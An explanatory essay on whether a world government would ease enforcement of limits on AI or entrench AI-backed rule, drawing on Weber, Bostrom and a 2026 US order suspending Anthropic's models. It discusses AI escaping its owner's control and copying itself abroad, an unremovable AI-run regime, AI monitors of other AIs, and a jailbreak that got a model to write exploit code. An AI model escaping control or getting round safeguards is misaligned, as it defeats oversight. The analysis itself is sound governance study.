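# Would a world government make coercive rule over AI, or by AI, easier to enforce?

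## The question: world government, the monopoly on violence and two kinds of enforcement

World government is the idea of placing all of humankind under one political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the underlying idea to ancient Chinese, Indian, Greek and Roman thought. Dante defended a version of it in the early fourteenth century, and atomic scientists campaigned for another after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its supporters have mostly wanted it to end war. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives the proposal another possible use. If some AI systems are too dangerous to build, or if one escapes its makers' control, somebody has to intervene, and only states can lawfully use force to do so, each on its own territory.

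Whether a single world authority would do better depends on what "enforcement" means, because the word covers two quite different things here.

One is the enforcement of limits on AI, meaning binding rules on who may build or run advanced systems, backed by force as a last resort. Demands for such rules are now common. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, wants every country to go further by licensing AI companies, making their executives criminally liable for significant harm, halting work on AI that improves itself, and barring companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from the market. All of these measures require someone who can make a company comply. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*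 (2026), which proposes gathering the chips behind large AIs into a few data centres under international supervision, states openly that this means force. By contrast, the "morally binding" commitment that executives of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*.

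Enforcement can also mean a regime enforcing its own rule over its subjects. Such a regime may be AI-backed, meaning that humans rule and AI supplies surveillance, administration or armed force, or AI-run, meaning that AI systems make the final decisions.

A single world authority might make limits on AI easier to enforce, but also make a bad regime very hard to remove, because no country would be outside its control. Limits on AI are hard to enforce while developers can move to a country that does not apply them. A bad government is easier to escape, and easier to bring down, while there are countries it does not control. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. It is less clear how far the benefit can be separated from the danger. A body with power only over advanced chips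 might offer much of the benefit with less of the danger, or it might gain wider powers.

### What states have and the world lacks

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), defined the state by its means because he held that no list of purposes could define it. A state, in his definition, is the human community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory. Weber thought force was the means peculiar to states and the one they fall back on, but not that they govern mostly by violence. Each part of the definition matters for AI.

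A state's monopoly on violence covers only its own territory. Its government can send police into a data centre at home, but it needs the host country's consent to send them into one abroad. Without that consent, it can only resort to pressure, sabotage or war.

In Weber's sense, a ruler is legitimate if its subjects believe it has the right to rule. They may accept it out of tradition, out of devotion to a leader's personal gifts (charisma), or because they believe in the validity of legal rules. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, applies this definition to the whole world and shows that it demands little morally. It excludes an armed gang that rules by violence alone, but monarchies, communist states and charismatic dictatorships can all qualify. A monopoly on violence can therefore be legitimate and still be dreadful to live under. An AI-run regime could also qualify if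 enough of its subjects came to think its rule was right.

The claim also has to succeed. A world parliament whose laws the strongest countries ignored would not be a state, because its claim would have failed.

Finally, the state may license others to use force, as it does with private security guards. Wendt infers from this that a world state would not need its own army. National armies could carry out its orders under a kind of subcontract, perhaps like NATO, provided that those in command of them could no longer decide to use force independently of one another. Wendt calls this condition "common power". It would require the United States and China to give up the right to go to war on their own judgment.

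Weber also noted that rulers need staff and equipment, and that staff obey partly because they fear losing their pay and honour. If AI did the work of police and clerks, a ruler would depend much less on people's willingness to serve.

The classic argument for such a monopoly comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that people without a common power over them fight for three reasons: competition, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory. Distrust drives even peaceable people to attack first for safety. Agreements do not remove it, because nobody can count on the other side to keep them without a visible power that punishes those who break them. Gathering in large numbers does not remove it either, because people who each follow their own judgment get in one another's way, and a few people acting together can subdue them. Hobbes's remedy is one power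 that keeps everyone in awe.

Hobbes did not extend the argument to states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that states protect their subjects' industry, so a world of many states does not bring individuals the misery of life with no state at all. He considered leagues between states lawful and useful "for the time they last". Wendt adds that states are harder to kill than people are. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work Wendt relies on, argued that missiles and nuclear weapons have changed this because one blow can now destroy a state. States therefore have the reason to submit to a common power that individuals have in Hobbes's argument. Against this, the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that a nuclear aggressor cannot expect to survive the war, which restrains states in a way that nothing restrains individuals in Hobbes's story.

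For AI, the answer to this dispute depends on whether AI would put states in the position of Hobbes's individuals. It would if it let one state disarm another without fear of retaliation, but not if it merely added to the arsenals on both sides.

No common power stands above states today. On 22 September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI. Later that day US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). No court could overrule Trump, and no police force could have enforced such a ruling.

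Wendt names three changes that would have to come first. States would have to stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all, and accept a procedure for making binding decisions about the use of their joint force. Wendt guesses that this will take one or two centuries and argues that it is inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little apart from death lies beyond human free will and social construction. A change that takes a century or more would come too late to help with the AI systems of the next decade.

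### World government and the arrangements people confuse with it

A world government, in the strict sense, has authority over all territory and can enforce its law on persons and on formerly sovereign states. Albert Einstein's 1946 proposal, for example, called for a government with a constitution that the nations had approved, power to settle their conflicts by judicial decision, and sole control of offensive weapons. The legal scholar Richard Falk, who opposes world government, lists the complete disarmament of states among its minimum features. Wendt's world state with national armies would not meet Falk's minimum. Whether member states keep their armies is probably more important to notice in a proposal than whether it is called a world government, since a state with an army can refuse an order in a way that a disarmed one cannot.

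In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the broader concept of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and outsiders gain by joining.

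A machine that quietly blocked certain weapons and otherwise left people alone would be a singleton but not a government in the ordinary sense. Conversely, a world government that a rebellious province could defeat would lack the first of Bostrom's powers, so it would not be a singleton. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, especially arms races. The *Singleton* entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, says that a singleton would end an arms race but would also remove the choice between ruling systems.

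A dominant state is much stronger than the rest but has no recognised authority over them. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a "New Republic" of Anglo-American dominance that would lead to a world state. In the modern version, Bostrom notes, whoever gained a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. A state that did this would become a singleton without a treaty or a vote, and at first it would probably lack legitimacy, in Weber's sense, outside its own borders.

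States create a treaty organisation by agreement and keep their own armies. Two examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, and the body that investigates alleged breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither has troops. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, describes the UN Security Council as the court of last resort behind these treaties, which in practice means that enforcement depends on what the major powers can agree on.

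"Federation" is the most ambiguous of these words. In a full federation, members give some powers to a common government and keep the rest. In 1949, Clarence Streit's Atlantic Union Committee proposed a federation of democracies that other countries could join as they adopted representative government and protected individual liberty. It would have become a world government only if every country eventually joined. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant used the same word for a much weaker league of free republics, with no power like that of a state. The European Union falls between the two, and Wendt thinks a completed version of it, extended to the whole world, would amount to a world state.

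Kant chose the weaker form because he had two fears about a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush freedom before it collapsed into anarchy. These fears are compatible because a world government could be too weak at one kind of enforcement and too strong at the other. It might fail to find a hidden computing cluster on another continent and still crush its critics.

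### Five steps that any enforcement must complete

To stop a company that trains an AI model larger than the law permits, in a data centre rented under another name, an enforcer must detect the breach, decide what to do, act, hold the result, and correct any mistakes. Baldwin and Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) divides the work of ordinary regulators into similar steps of detecting bad behaviour, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing how well it worked and modifying it. The paper applies these steps to British environmental and fisheries controls, where nobody doubts that the state can overpower the offender. With AI, and still more with another government, the enforcer's ability to do so is in doubt, so deciding and holding need separate attention.

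Detection gets the most discussion, and by itself it achieves little. The American strategist Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of discovery will not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. A little algebra shows the force of this. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection, r the chance that anyone responds to a detected breach, and C the penalty on top of losing the gain. Cheating pays when

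(1 − pr) × G > pr × C.

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors catch 90 per cent of breaches but governments respond to only 20 per cent of those. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed about four and a half times the gain. Perfect inspection would lower that multiple only to four, while doubling the chance of a response would bring it below two. If the response only restores the earlier position, so that C is zero, cheating is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. Roberts quotes Iklé's summary of the cheat's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

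Someone must then decide that a breach has occurred and how to respond. Inside a state, a court or agency does this, and its ruling binds people who disagree. Among states, each government judges for itself, and their interests differ. Roberts found that Middle Eastern countries cared little about North Korea's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian countries little about Iraq's conduct, because neither group felt much threatened. AI might be different if it really endangers everyone, but governments would still have to believe that it does.

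Acting is the physical part: seizing the chips, cutting the power or arresting people, or, across a border, imposing sanctions or using military force. It requires strength on the spot, and speed matters if the AI can copy itself elsewhere.

The result of enforcement then has to last. A raid that shuts down one data centre leaves behind people who know how to build the model, and perhaps copies of it. Iklé expected international sanctions to fade because the injured country would have other business with the violator and the public would soon forget the violation. A permanent police force has an obvious advantage here over a coalition that must form again each time.

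Proposals for enforcement most easily leave out the correction of mistakes. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it said was involved in weapons work, and Roberts records that it apparently never convinced critics of this. A bombing can't be reversed on appeal, whereas courts within a state can at least free a prisoner or order compensation. The doubts of other governments act as a rough check between states, though Roberts warns that some governments find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

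An AI-backed regime goes through the same first four steps, with opponents in place of illegal developers, and the same improvements in surveillance and automated force would help it just as much. The two cases differ at correction, because the mistake may be the regime itself. Bostrom lists what limits the damage a bad state can do in a divided world: rivals overtake it, other states intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign ideas and technology filter in, and better-run societies give reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these. Correction would have to come from within, and a singleton is by definition able to prevent internal threats to its supremacy.

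## Identifying the threat and the authority it calls for

The authority needed to stop a dangerous AI depends on who is building or using it. Police can arrest a lone hacker but not a nuclear-armed government. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known attempt to match threats to authorities. It covers dangerous technology of every kind, with AI as one of several examples.

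### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions cannot be undone. He imagines a history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

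He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

Three features define the default condition. States cannot reliably watch and intercept individuals and small groups, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes their plans. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great loss to themselves.

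Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it.
- **Type 2a:** a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it.
- **Type 2b:** a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary gain, as drivers and factories would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
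- **Type 0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause the disaster by accident.

The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 shows how a type 0 accident could happen. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. No form of government protects well against this type of accident, because by definition the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated. A world government working from the same wrong calculation would go ahead too.

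The other types expose two gaps in governance. States lack the preventive policing needed to reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act. Internationally, nobody can reliably make governments cooperate when they have strong reasons to defect.

Closing the first gap does not close the second. Suppose two rival states had police so effective that no citizen of either could build a weapon in secret. If a new way of tracking submarines then let either side destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in one attack, each government would still have a reason to attack first, and its police would not stop it because they work for the government.

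Bostrom thinks better policing at home might even make such conflicts worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance could also reduce such conflicts by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds the harmful effect at least as plausible as long as states have no reliable way to settle their disputes.

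He writes that with effective global governance, the solution to a dangerous first-strike technology "becomes trivial": prohibit every state from using it, and inspect as intrusively as necessary. But he assumes the governance is effective, and most of the difficulty lies in achieving that, because the authority would have to make a nuclear-armed state obey. His argument also requires less than a world government. Under his hypothesis, it would be enough if a single superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, and the authority would need power only over the gravest disputes.

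### How good the policing would have to be

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. This is a guess, but it shows how demanding preventive policing would be. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them tried to destroy a city, the expected number of lost cities would fall below one only if police let through fewer than 1 in 8,000. At exactly that rate, if the attempts were independent, the chance of losing at least one city would still be about 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, police could let through only about 1 in 800,000.

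The standard depends on how much damage each attack does. If each one killed a million people, about 1,200 would have to succeed before the deaths reached Bostrom's 15 per cent. Police who stopped 86 per cent of the attackers would keep the death toll below his threshold, but the world would still lose more than a thousand cities. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions, police would have to stop every attack.

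Partial success in stopping attackers would also reduce the risk less than proportionally. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each power of ten in that range as roughly equally likely. He concludes that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This fits the arithmetic, since the range covers about 3.9 powers of ten and halving moves only 0.3 of one, or about 8 per cent of the range. On the same assumption, police who stopped nine attackers in ten would cut the risk by only about a quarter.

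These numbers are also why a threat from individuals can call for authority over states. A country of 10 million that refused to monitor its people would contain about ten of the 8,000. Bostrom says that for a pathogen of this kind, even one such refusal would be unacceptable, including one by a well-governed country whose constitution protects privacy. A world government could overrule the refusal. But that would not make the police better at their work, and today's police, who fail to prevent many ordinary murders, fall far short of the required standard.

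To illustrate what might counter the threat, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and human officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. He writes that if the system cost around US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

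For 8 billion people, the cost would be $1.12 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output both at market exchange rates (the nominal figure) and at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

| Measure of world output | Output in 2019 | Cost as a share | Projected output in 2026 | Cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | 1.27% | $126.3 trillion | 0.89% |
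| Purchasing power parity | $140.6 trillion | 0.80% | $222.8 trillion | 0.50% |

In nominal terms, the claim was slightly too optimistic when the paper came out but is correct now, and in purchasing-power terms it was correct all along. Part of the nominal improvement comes from inflation, which raises world output in dollars while the US$140 stays fixed. The nominal comparison probably suits cameras and computers better, since countries buy them at world prices, while the purchasing-power comparison suits the wages of local officers.

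The bigger weakness is that US$140 is an assumption about future prices, and nobody has costed the system. The trend does support the assumption. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI dramatically reducing the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and treats this as a help to authoritarian rule. Some countries could also afford the system far less easily than the world average suggests. In a country that produces US$1,000 per person a year, the tags would take 14 per cent of output, so richer countries would have to fund them or accept a gap in coverage.

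### Five AI threats and who could stop them

A person acting alone who misuses an AI model, for example to design a pathogen, is a type 1 threat. Stopping this person takes preventive policing wherever a capable model is available, and some authority over countries that will not police it themselves. This is much easier if the model runs only on its developer's computers, where the developer can watch for suspicious requests. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored providers would synthesise DNA as a service and nobody else could buy the machines.

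A company that trains a model more powerful than the law allows is easier to deter with punishment than the apocalyptic residual, because it has premises, staff and bank accounts and wants to stay in business. Its home state already has the authority to enforce the law against it. That authority is no longer enough if the company can move abroad, or if it is racing foreign rivals and its government does not want to fall behind them. In a footnote, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a possible type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

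When the threat is a state programme, the government is the offender, so its own police will not stop it. Other states can bargain with it, threaten it or attack it. A world authority could give it orders, but a state that still had its army could refuse them. The case for an authority above states is strongest here, but such an authority is also hardest to establish.

An AI acting outside its owner's control might need only a local response. If it runs in one data centre, the operator or the local police can cut the power. If it has copied itself to several countries, all of them have to act quickly, because any surviving copy can spread again. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that governance will have to reach well beyond national borders. It also proposes building AI "policing agents" that would monitor other AI systems and intervene when their behaviour crossed a set risk threshold.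 The paper acknowledges two serious problems with these agents. AI systems are so opaque that abnormal behaviour is hard to define, and the agents could themselves become tools of abusive surveillance.

In the remaining case, an AI already governs. The police answer to it, so stronger policing strengthens the threat. Help has to come from another state or from subjects who still control something the regime needs. Of the five cases, this is the only one in which unifying authority beforehand could make rescue harder.

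Bostrom comes closest to this case in a note about regimes that kill much of their own population. Today this is usually a bad idea for a ruler because it risks revolt and economic collapse, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both risks. He thinks they would probably also weaken the motive, because the ruler could stay in power without mass killing and could easily afford to give everyone a high standard of living. His argument offers some reassurance about massacres, but no reason to think that anyone could remove the regime.

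### Where AI fits the typology badly

An AI model can move from one type of threat to another during its life. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are rare, expensive and hard to hide because of the electricity they use. At this stage an enforcer can control AI as it would nuclear weapons, by restricting the materials. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less hardware than training required. A single theft can therefore give lone misusers a model that took a state programme to build. Bostrom says that restricting materials works well against some threats but fails where the ingredients are already everywhere. Both can be true of the same AI system, the first before its weights get out and the second after.

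So an enforcer that controls chips has its best chance before training finishes. Afterwards it may need to watch individuals, with all the difficulties of the 8,000. According to Bostrom, whether such watching can work depends on how long the destructive act takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether police can tell them apart from harmless activity. A large training run is slow and visible, but harder to distinguish from harmless activity because dangerous and useful models train on the same machines. Misuse of a copied model may be quick, hidden, and hard to distinguish from harmless use.

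The one-in-a-million calculation does not apply to AI systems acting on their own. It assumes that people differ and decide independently, whereas copies of a model share the same training. Among a million copies, the number willing to do something terrible might be zero or a million, so a failure could be much larger. An inspector who carefully tests one copy also learns a good deal about the rest, which is not true of people.

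The line between accident and race is also blurred. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten more years. They might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Hitler would get one first. He counts this as type 2a, since competition would have caused the disaster. AI developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, so the same launch could look like a type 0 accident to one observer and a type 2a race to another. A world authority could stop the race, but it would allow the launch if it shared the developers' mistaken confidence.

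### Does the hypothesis overstate the need for government?

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He gives no overall verdict on whether they are desirable, and says his paper contains "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because people already know them well. The paper is therefore not a complete case for world government.

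The economist Robin Hanson objected to this omission in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of the paper. He argued that if Bostrom looks for new and unfamiliar benefits of governance, somebody should look equally hard for new and unfamiliar harms. Hanson described one such harm in *Beware Competent World Govt*, which warns of a world government that is good at its job but has bad values.

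Hanson also doubted the trend that makes the hypothesis seem urgent. He had seen no data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, as many people in technology believe. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal. He had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

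This is good evidence that the danger has not been rising steadily, but much weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns a future invention that might break with the past, as the atomic bomb did for states. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a weapons expert, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off.

Hanson's more general worry is that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios support more government and others support less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom would presumably answer that a surveillance system takes many years to build, while the warning before a disaster might last only hours or days. The superpowers also lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades and only partly disarmed, which suggests that a visible threat does not produce cooperation by itself.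 This answer has some force for AI, but it supports preparing early and does not show that the preparation has to be a panopticon.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* adds two proposals to Bostrom's remedies. One is to map possible technologies in advance, so that society can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. The map would help only if somebody then stopped people from developing the dangerous ones, so the problem of enforcement remains. The other is to reduce the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which Ćirković thinks radicalises a significant part of it. If that is right, oppressive surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. If it doubled their number to 16,000, the police would have to be twice as good at stopping them just to keep the risk the same. The size of the effect is unknown, since Ćirković's main illustration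 is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

Other critics ask who would decide whether surveillance is needed. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, say that the hypothesis leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance", and they fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that a remedy does more harm than good, and calls for more democratic judgement of remedies. Both objections count against letting the people who would run the surveillance decide whether the world needs it, though neither shows that the dangers are unreal.

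Nielsen proposes the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. Under this hypothesis, technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is. He treats the two views as ends of a range and thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from where people stand on it. Someone near the friendly end can reasonably ask for only ordinary regulation of AI companies. Someone near Bostrom's end has a reason to want the 1-in-8,000 standard met, but still has to show that a government able to meet it would be less dangerous than the threat.

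## Acting against a company or an AI inside one state

A state can usually stop a company on its own territory by sending it a letter. The US government sent one to Anthropic, a leading AI developer, on 12 June 2026, and by that night the company had withdrawn its two newest models in every country. People still dispute whether the order was lawful or necessary.

### Why a letter is usually enough

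If a company refuses an order from its own government, the government will fine it. If it doesn't pay, officials will seize its property, and if its managers resist, police will arrest them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky quotes the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who traced the same steps from an unpaid tax bill to a shooting. Few companies hold out beyond the fine, because they can foresee that resistance would end in force and that no other army would defend them.

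The order to Anthropic relied on export-control law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. The bureau's *Penalties* page lists up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation. Prison is a threat to managers however rich the company is. The maximum administrative fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. One such fine would be negligible for Anthropic, whose latest valuation had topped $900 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But if the bureau counted one violation for each of a million foreign users, the administrative fines alone could reach about $374 billion.

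Both probabilities in the earlier inequality for cheating are close to one here. p is high because anyone can check whether a public model is still online, and r is high because the government that sends the order also commands the police. If a breach has a 99 per cent chance of drawing a response, defiance is worthwhile only when the gain is more than 99 times the penalty. In the earlier example, where governments seldom responded, the penalty had to be several times the gain to deter cheating. A secret training run would be harder to detect than a public model, so p would be lower.

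Fear is probably only part of the explanation. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The models stayed up past the deadline and came down that evening, after a written order arrived. The same government, with the same police, made both demands, but the written order cited a law and threatened penalties under it. Anthropic also said publicly that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, although it objected to this use of that power. Its position is close to Weber's third ground of legitimacy, a belief in the validity of legal rules.

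None of this deters an AI directly, since nobody can fine or imprison a model. The law reaches it through the people who control its computers, so an order works only if they can carry it out. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in July, that would require shutdown controls and let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. If an AI had already copied itself to other people's machines, the state would have to find each machine and deal with its owner. It has the authority to do that inside its own borders, but finding the machines in time would be hard.

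### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky published his essay in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. He wants states to ban superintelligence, by force if necessary, and had to explain why that does not justify attacks on AI companies.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes lawful force from private violence. Lawful force, when it works well, comes from a short list of sources with rules that people can learn, so anyone can avoid it by obeying. It can still be very unjust, but a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest at least knows how to avoid being shot. Private violence can come from anyone for any reason, so people cannot predict or avoid it.

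Yudkowsky also argues that private violence would fail. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, Google would replace him. If a researcher were missing, others would soon make the same discoveries. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy its share of chips, because the chip maker Nvidia already sells everything it can make. He thinks stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay the same disaster slightly, whereas closing one coal-fired power station does leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He believes only a ban that applies everywhere would work, so he also wants states to be ready to strike an illegal data centre abroad.

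Most of this argument applies to governments as well as to people who attack with petrol bombs. On this argument, a state that shut down only one AI company would mainly redirect the supply of chips to the others. Lawful force has an advantage over such attacks only if it covers the whole industry.

Yudkowsky adds that, statistically, nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often than violent ones, especially in states with functioning police. One reader who replied to the essay had reviewed the research on protests and was 80 per cent confident that violent ones probably don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones probably do. Another answered that successful violent groups intimidate people into not calling them violent, and that few researchers want to publish a finding that violence works. The argument about replacement does not depend on this dispute, because it concerns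 how the AI industry works.

A more damaging reply accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that predictability is unique to states. According to this reader, Parliament was justified in using force against King Charles I in the English Civil War of the 1640s because it kept to norms the Crown was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. States can also be capricious, for example when rulers make exceptions for themselves or prosecutors choose whom to charge.

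The example gives little support to private violence, because Parliament was an old institution that levied taxes and raised an army, which makes it more like a rival government than a man with a petrol bomb. But the reader is right that state backing does not guarantee the quality Yudkowsky values. A monopoly on violence reduces the number of people who may use force against a company, but it does not ensure that those people follow rules the company could have learned in advance, as the order to Anthropic shows.

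### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to defend software against attack. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about Fable's release several times and that the government had not objected.

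On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

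An official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to the company source, Anthropic was told of a national security threat in the 1 p.m. call but given no details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic therefore had less than five hours between the formal order and the shutdown, or most of a day if the morning's attempts at persuasion count as notice.

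Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must obtain a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. That included people in allied countries, many foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt" all new releases of frontier models.

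Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the public lost access.

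By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, rapid warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. A letter about one fault had therefore given the government a much larger say in how the company releases its products.

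### How an export law reached users in every country

The Department cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the same act lets the Department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

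Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It is private, takes effect at once and does not require the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Another rule, on "deemed exports", treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so a law about exports could apply to an engineer in California.

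But using a model over the internet may not be an export. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Department held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bill would have been unnecessary if the Department already had that power.

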